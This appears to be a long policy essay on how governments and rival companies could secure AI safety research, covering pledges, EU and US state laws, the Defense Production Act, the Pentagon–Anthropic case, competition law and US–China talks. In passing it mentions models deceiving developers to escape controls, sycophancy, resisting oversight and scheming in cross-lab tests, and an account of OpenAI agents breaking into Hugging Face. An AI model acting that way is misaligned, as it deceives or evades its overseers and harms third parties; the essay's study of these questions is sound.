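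Pledges are quick to make. The accord went from dinner conversation to signature in about a week, whereas Congress took 18 months after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass the law that let inspectors into American plants. AI models change a great deal in 18 months. It is also fair to say that the companies agreed quickly because the accord required little of them. Speed matters most where the promised action is simple, such as reporting an incident or letting testers in.

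Companies know more than officials about which tests are practical. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow a common approach across countries with different legal systems. But officials can use the companies' knowledge without letting them write the rules alone. For example, the chemical industry helped draft the inspection procedures of the 1990s, which governments then made binding.

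Whether pledges lead to law is more disputed. There is some precedent, since European and Californian rules now include safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul. Just Security describes the June order as scaffolding for a mandatory regime, and the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), thinks it could become the basis for more substantial oversight. When the president withdrew the May draft, however, Lawfare argued that voluntary measures had become the "ceiling" of the administration's policy instead of its floor. The accord's signers, more than three years after the first White House pledge, said only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

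The main argument against pledges is that a company can leave when keeping its word becomes expensive. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, but it makes the promise least reliable under strong competition. Defenders can point out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and that investors can sue a listed company that misled them. But these remedies punish false statements and wouldn't make a company's scientists work with Chinese colleagues. States also withdraw from cooperation, as the Soviet Union did when it had the American seismometers switched off in 1987.

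Vagueness is easier to fix. The two scorers in the study of the White House commitments initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments, largely because of ambiguous wording. Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges set specific goals, fit each company's role and require public reports. They cite a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images as a step in that direction. It gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. But breaches of precise pledges are easier to see, so companies will probably sign fewer of them or insist on promising less.

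Companies have also become more active in writing their own duties. At a G7 meeting in the summer of 2026, company leaders proposed that governments share some oversight with them through a joint standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. That seems a sensible compromise. Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, but Microsoft and Amazon have not accepted it, which weakens his argument.

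In the hypothetical case, the US government would have done better to get the company's pledge before making its own to Beijing. A useful pledge would name the Chinese laboratory, the number of staff and months, the models on which the partners would test the detector, and how much of the method the company would explain. The company might well agree to such terms if it helped to write them. It could still withdraw halfway through the study, unless the government had also given it a contract, a payment or a legal duty that deterred it from doing so.

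## Laws, purchasing power and compulsion

The argument's fourth premise is that governments lack the power over AI companies that they had over their own laboratories. Companies can't opt out of a statute as they can abandon a pledge, and by late 2026 some governments could require developers to test their models, report accidents and publish safety plans. It is much harder to compel developers to do useful research or to talk frankly with a rival's scientists.

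### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The strictest Western law is the European Union's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

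A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties. Signers promise to write a safety framework and to assess four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They report the results to the European Commission's AI Office, usually by the time they release the model. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed, but none of the leading Chinese developers had. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act.

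The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the act did not change that date. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw its model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so its maximum fine at that rate would be about $2 billion.

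The Commission could probably make the hypothetical company explain how it tests its models for deception, which bears on loss of control. But officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so they couldn't forward the explanation to Beijing. Instead, because the act applies equally to American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, the AI Office could gather comparable reports from both and publish the general pattern. Each country would learn something about how the other's models fail, although their scientists couldn't question each other.

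### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

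One kind of reportable incident is close to the test case. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives it to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer with a good detector would therefore sometimes find incidents it has to report. The law doesn't require any company to build one, and a company that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report. The published framework partly offsets the incentive to look less carefully, because outsiders can see how a company says it looks for problems and the state can penalise it for not doing what it says.

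New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended the following spring to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation for all models; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the riskiest | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
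| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Anthropic takes in $67 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The American fines are therefore too small by themselves to deter a leading developer, though it could lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken a safety law. Both states also let companies leave trade secrets out of what they publish. The company in the test case could comply with both laws by stating that it screens its models for deception, without explaining how.

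### Federal bills and pre-emption

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and in September 2026 senators from both parties were discussing a bill to do so.

Their draft would have given Washington much more power in exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to place a duty of care on developers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that this duty would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it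 was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, then sought unanimous consent to pass a separate bill requiring safety reviews. A Republican blocked it by objecting, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Because a single objection was enough, the bill's failure is little indication of how many senators supported it. After both efforts failed, the United States was left with state laws, voluntary federal reviews and whatever officials could do under older statutes.

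A power to block releases would matter for joint research even if the law never mentioned research. In June, Anthropic accepted security commitments when the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on two models. An agency that could hold back a model worth billions of dollars could ask for much more, including help with a study, although a court might object if the request was unrelated to the model's safety.

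### What the Defense Production Act could order

The strongest of those older statutes is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders first, pay them to expand production, and collect information about industry. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

President Biden used the information power on AI in October 2023. His executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the order fell well short of seizure but established that the state could demand unusual insight into frontier models. The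 precedent is weaker than that suggests, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a rule for regular reports, and no court decided whether the Defense Production Act authorised such requirements.

In the test case, the information power is the most useful one. Officials could argue that they needed to know about the detector to judge whether AI systems were fit for defence, and could demand documents and sworn testimony. The act makes them keep information confidential if the company asks, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. That exception may be the closest thing in existing law to the authority Washington lacks under the Trade Secrets Act. To use it, a president would have to conclude that the United States was less safe while Chinese developers lacked the detector.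 There is some case for this, since a deceptive model in a Chinese command system could endanger Americans. But the company could sue for compensation under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, and Beijing would receive a file without anyone to explain it.

The power to set priorities would achieve less. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. The hypothetical company has never sold its detector, so it could probably refuse. If it did sell deception screening as a service, the government could require it to screen particular models before serving other customers, but the order wouldn't oblige it to teach anyone how the screening works. Wilful violators face a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The threat of prison would give executives a strong reason to comply, but it can't make scientists devise better experiments,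 and scientists can resign.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic during a contract dispute. The dispute became the clearest test so far of how hard the US government can press an AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

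That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

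On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Using the Act this way was also legally doubtful, because the regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms.

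Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it, like the Pentagon, up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

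Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions under each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco took one case and suspended the measures in March while she considered it. The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation at issue there. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

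Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do this. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The judge held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, but said the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

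The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute before it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to manipulating a system as well as sabotaging it. The majority held that the statute can cover a company's conduct whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce contract limits the Pentagon found unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable because almost every software licence limits what the customer may do.

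Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run, but it can't impose the wider boycott.

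### How much pressure a customer can apply

The Pentagon contract gave the government little leverage. It was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The boycott was the government's strongest source of pressure. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" because defence contractors and similar customers would leave. Judge Lin struck down the boycott, but Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public and had to take the threat very seriously.

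Anthropic nevertheless kept its two restrictions, so the government didn't get the one thing it had demanded. The government still wanted the company's help. In April the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the case, while White House officials discussed further work with Amodei. Four days after losing in the appeals court, Amodei signed the White House accord with the president. Evidently, even a dispute this bitter didn't prevent cooperation where both sides wanted it.

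The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits the company considered necessary for safety. It had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Many people who share Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons would also prefer elected officials to set the limits. But anyone who proposes stronger government power over AI companies to get more safety research should expect officials to use it for other purposes too. In this case, the government used its procurement power, which could also reward companies for joining a safety study, to punish Anthropic for being more cautious than its customer.

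The dispute could also make a joint study harder. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the dispute as proof that Washington won't let a company's safety commitments override national security. They might then suspect that an American company's scientists were taking part on the Pentagon's behalf, especially if the government had forced the company to join.

### Nationalisation and state-led laboratories

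If the US government owned a leading developer, it would be much closer to the position of the Cold War governments. It could assign staff to a study and decide which methods to release. In November 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people across all fields. But under its plan, the government would sign long contracts with leading companies rather than take them over.

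Seizing a company would be difficult. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could nationalise an AI developer by law, but the government would have to pay for the company. Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading was about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The staff could also leave, and a rival would hire them immediately.

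For these reasons The Cairo Review expects control to grow in stages. Governments would first demand information, then require permission for some training runs or releases, and then draw companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. They would take ownership only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred, such as a model with a dangerous new capability or a Chinese breakthrough. The Review calls the earlier stages "soft nationalization" and considers them under way in the United States. The term is too broad to be much help here because it covers both safety reports and government command of a laboratory. The US government could promise to share a company's research with China only if it had something close to command over that company.

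A minority stake in an AI company probably wouldn't let the government direct the company's research. President Trump raised the possibility of public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, and the government had already taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. That stake gives the government a share of Intel's profits, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

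Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together at highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot project and gradually absorb the remaining private projects. Governments would then control both the laboratory and its secrets, which would remove the main difference between AI and Cold War science. However, agreements with adversaries are the fifth and last step of the plan, after the partnership has absorbed the private projects. Officials who had just moved frontier research behind several layers of security would probably be slow to share it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission was with fusion research.

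### How Beijing directs its companies

China's government already has many of the powers that American proposals would create. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their algorithms and, in many cases, pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support national intelligence work. Officials can also start a cybersecurity review, allocate computing power, direct state-owned companies to buy from a favoured developer, or tell a company what they want. A company that expects to need government approval soon has a strong reason to agree, even when no law requires it to.

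The Cairo Review calls this steering and argues that it makes formal nationalisation unnecessary in most circumstances. Beijing might go further if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or in a military crisis over Taiwan, but it would probably start with tighter licensing and compulsory access. Beijing's main difficulty is that leading developers depend on talented engineers, open research networks and freedom to experiment, all of which heavy control could damage. Chinese policy documents support this reading, since they repeatedly promise better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes.

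In the test case, Beijing could probably make a Chinese company bring models, computing power and staff to the joint study. But officials might also use Beijing's greater power over companies to tell the engineers what to leave out. The Americans would have no way of knowing, so they would have less reason to trust what they heard.

### When a licence includes a duty to do research

Besides regulating companies' conduct, governments have made them carry out research as a condition of selling a product. In September 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the makers of long-acting opioid painkillers to study how often long-term patients misused the drugs, became addicted, overdosed or died. Under a 2007 law, the agency can require such studies after approving a drug and can fine companies that fail to do them. The competing manufacturers formed a consortium to conduct the research.

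In July 2025 the agency required new safety warnings on opioid painkillers, based partly on two large studies from the programme. So a government can compel rival companies to do joint safety research that may count against their own products. But the warnings came almost 12 years after the order, enough time for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

The opioid studies were easier to enforce because the agency knew the harm it was worried about, could specify what to measure, and could review the study plans before work began. The companies also didn't have to reveal how they made their drugs. A regulator could similarly require every AI developer to run the same deception tests, pay for an independent study, and publish how often its detectors failed. It could check whether they had complied, and Chinese researchers could read the results.

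A regulator could not specify the promised study in the same way, because the American scientists would have to work out why the detector failed on a Chinese model, and an official would rarely know if they were holding something back. A grant works better than a penalty here, because a funder can choose people who want to solve the problem and renew it if they make progress.

The United States also has no licence for frontier models to which Congress could attach such a duty. The drug agency could order the opioid studies because it already decided who could sell the drugs. Comsat accepted its unusual duties because Congress wrote them into the law that created it. For AI, Congress would first have to create a licence, and in September 2026 the Senate could not agree even on mandatory safety reviews.

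## Joint safety research between rival companies and rival states

Congress has given no agency the power to order AI companies to do joint research, so any cooperation between them is voluntary. American developers have exchanged some safety information and tested each other's models. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but have not announced any joint research.

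### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, a few days after their safety pledge at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum runs an AI Safety Fund, which began with a little over $10 million and pays independent researchers. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement that lets members share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

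Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the information-sharing agreement works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members warn each other about serious problems or mostly pass on things they would have published anyway. The fund lets companies pay for research without showing their competitors anything, which helps outside researchers but is closer to philanthropy than to joint work. Felstead thinks direct agreements between two laboratories could allow closer cooperation, because they can include binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise.

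### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies switched off some of the external safeguards that apply to ordinary users so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

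Anthropic mostly used long simulated conversations to look for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with crimes or resisting oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including questions about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, invented facts or schemed against their operators. They were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but resisted some bypass attempts less well than OpenAI's o3. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions and got more of them wrong.

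Both companies published some results that made the competitor look better, which is a fairly good sign that they reported honestly. Each company's tests could also catch problems that the other's might have missed. But the exercise covered only released models, which anyone with an account could already use, and Felstead calls this restriction a potential shortfall. Neither company had to hand over its tests or explain how it trained its models.

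This format would not work for the hypothetical company's deception detector. The detector needs a model's activations, so one of the two companies would have to reveal more than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Even the 2025 exercise took place amid some distrust. Between the testing and the publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

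### What competition law allows

Competition law is a common explanation for why companies don't do more joint safety research. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

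Felstead thinks most joint safety research would probably survive a legal challenge. Competitors can test each other's models, share incident reports or build a model for safety experiments with little legal risk. The risk is larger if they also exchange release dates, pricing plans or other commercially sensitive information. Two companies that agreed to charge a minimum price to fund their safety work would be breaking the law, even if their intentions were good.

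An agreement to stop or delay development is legally much riskier, because a court could treat it as a restriction on output. Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies come to pause work.

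| How the pause comes about | Legal risk according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides by itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because the companies have made no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because courts usually condemn output restrictions outright |
| Each company signs with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
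| A law or regulation requires the pause | None under competition law |

Felstead considers several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many research ventures. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss. The act does not cover output restrictions, and Felstead suggests amending it to include safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption of this kind for information and assistance that help prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models.

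The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with a safe harbour for safety research, without Congress. They withdrew their previous guidelines, issued in 2000, in December 2024. Companies can also describe a project to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. No frontier developer had done so when Felstead wrote, possibly because the department can decline to answer, which would leave the company more worried. Neither guidelines nor a favourable answer would stop a private lawsuit.

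It's hard to know how much joint research competition law prevents. Anthropic asked regulators for clearer guidance in 2024 but went ahead with the OpenAI exercise the next year without an exemption. A broad exemption could also let established companies use safety meetings to agree on rules that keep newcomers out. The Law Reform Institute's draft would therefore let regulators ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even where the exemption applied.

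In the test case, the company could probably explain its detector to another American developer without breaking competition law. Agreeing with that developer not to release any model that failed the test would be legally riskier. A Chinese partner wouldn't change this much, because the Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations.

### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed an agreement of the riskier kind. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

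Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n). A model that gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 would have a perplexity of √(2 × 8) = 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

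The measure has some advantages for an agreement between competitors. It is a single number, takes little computation, and usually keeps improving as developers train larger models on more data, whereas ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly every question right. But it doesn't directly show how a model compares with people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small models predicted the next token better than humans did. Developers would therefore have to work out separately which scores correspond to dangerous abilities.

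Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text, so a company could respect the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

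Companies could game a perplexity score because it depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Competitors would need to use the same passages, keep them out of their training data and correct for differences in how their models divide text. OpenAI measured its progress on its internal code, which it would probably not want to share with Anthropic or a Chinese developer. Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, though it could still be useful alongside tests of what models can do.

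Competition law would be a second obstacle, since the companies would be agreeing to hold back their products. Felstead's analysis suggests they would face much less legal risk if a government made the limit law. But publishing comparable figures, as Kaplan did, is easier to defend and would give competitors some practice in checking each other's claims before anyone had to slow down.

### The Singapore Consensus

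Researchers already have a shared list of safety problems, and working on them doesn't require anyone to slow AI development. In April 2025, the Singapore government held a conference for more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who published the first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* the following month. According to Wired, the meeting drew researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, from universities including MIT and Tsinghua, and from government institutes in the United States, China and several other countries.

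The 2025 agenda covered the same kinds of research as the 2026 edition, except for work on preparing society, which was added in 2026. Its topics included forecasting the effects of dangerous abilities, specifying what people want from a system, and intervening when a released system misbehaves.

The consensus also identified areas of mutual interest, where competing companies or countries gain from sharing results. It compared them to aircraft manufacturers, which exchange safety information because a crash damages the whole industry. This is a good argument for sharing a list of model failures, but a weaker one for sharing the deception detector, which its owner hopes to sell.

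The agenda is not binding. It sets no budget or deadlines and assigns no projects to companies or governments. A researcher from OpenAI or Tsinghua could help write it without committing their employer to anything, which is probably one reason so many people could take part. Funders in different countries can still use it to support complementary work. The British government's Alignment Project, for example, funds research on several of the same problems.

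### Which research suits rival states

Bucknall and colleagues go further than the Singapore list by asking which research rival states could do together without making themselves less secure. They identify four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or it could help a rival catch up. It could reveal other national secrets, such as weaknesses in the computer networks that a hacking test simulates. A partner could also use its access to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

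Safety research can advance capabilities because the two are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce better-rated ones, made models safer and much more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, but it also improves the model's performance, and some developers have built the instruction into their products.

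Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of research.

| Area | Examples | Main concerns | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used; audits whose results others can check | Inspectors may learn about hardware or security; a partner could plant a backdoor that fakes compliance | Better |
| Protocols | Common safety frameworks, definitions of an incident, standards for protecting model weights | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Better |
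| Infrastructure | Shared testing software, a joint computing cluster, systems for monitoring AI | Partners could misuse or tamper with it | Worse |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities, research on whether tests are reliable | Some techniques improve models, and some tests require secrets or privileged access | Worse |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms a claim that one side has already made, whereas an evaluation may discover something new. The partners can therefore agree in advance what an inspector will learn. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, set a similar limit by allowing only certified sensors with a set resolution. The researchers suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also admit that the methods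 are immature. For example, techniques for mathematically proving that a system meets its specification don't yet work on open-ended language models.

Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much. This makes them relatively safe but limits what a rival can learn from them. A common definition of an AI incident would be useful, though agreeing on one is closer to diplomacy than to research. The study doesn't compare the benefits of the four areas, and it says governments shouldn't avoid the harder two.

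The ranking is a judgement about types of research, based mainly on what states might lose. Companies would probably agree with much of it, because evaluations can also expose their most valuable methods. But verification needs more help from companies than its high ranking might suggest. Governments opened their own nuclear test sites for the Joint Verification Experiment, but inspectors checking a training run would usually need access to a company's data centre.

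The promised study of the deception detector falls in one of the harder areas, since it aims to discover how models behave. However, Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly evaluate systems for monitoring AI without the same risk of improving each other's models. The partners could first train a small, downloadable model to deceive in known ways, then check which lies the detector caught. Neither country would reveal anything about its best models, but the American company would still have to explain some of its method.

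### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the dialogue nor the agreement set up joint research.

Trump and Xi discussed a new official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established the dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

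Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On the morning of 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote the next day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But on 26 September Xinhua announced that the two sides had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" and the Chinese government said "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

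Bessent's plans for November were somewhat closer to research. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models at the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions neither a separate round of the dialogue nor a working channel.

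It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had described the leaders' meeting as a way to advance the dialogue, so the US government may count that meeting as the round. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement in Shenzhen but didn't say what the guardrails were, and Bessent's account the next day was much narrower. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

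### Who would have to report an incident

A channel between governments is useful only if each government knows what has happened in its own companies. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A direct line also doesn't guarantee an answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

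In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the US government was behind it. Washington could have answered only after OpenAI had explained what its agents were doing.

No federal law clearly requires an AI company to report such an incident so that it can be shared through the channel with Beijing. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a break-in that injured nobody might not meet the law's definition. These reports go to the state, which can choose whether to pass them to the federal government. Federal officials would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing. The federal government could also demand information under the Defense Production Act, but it would first have to know that an incident had happened.

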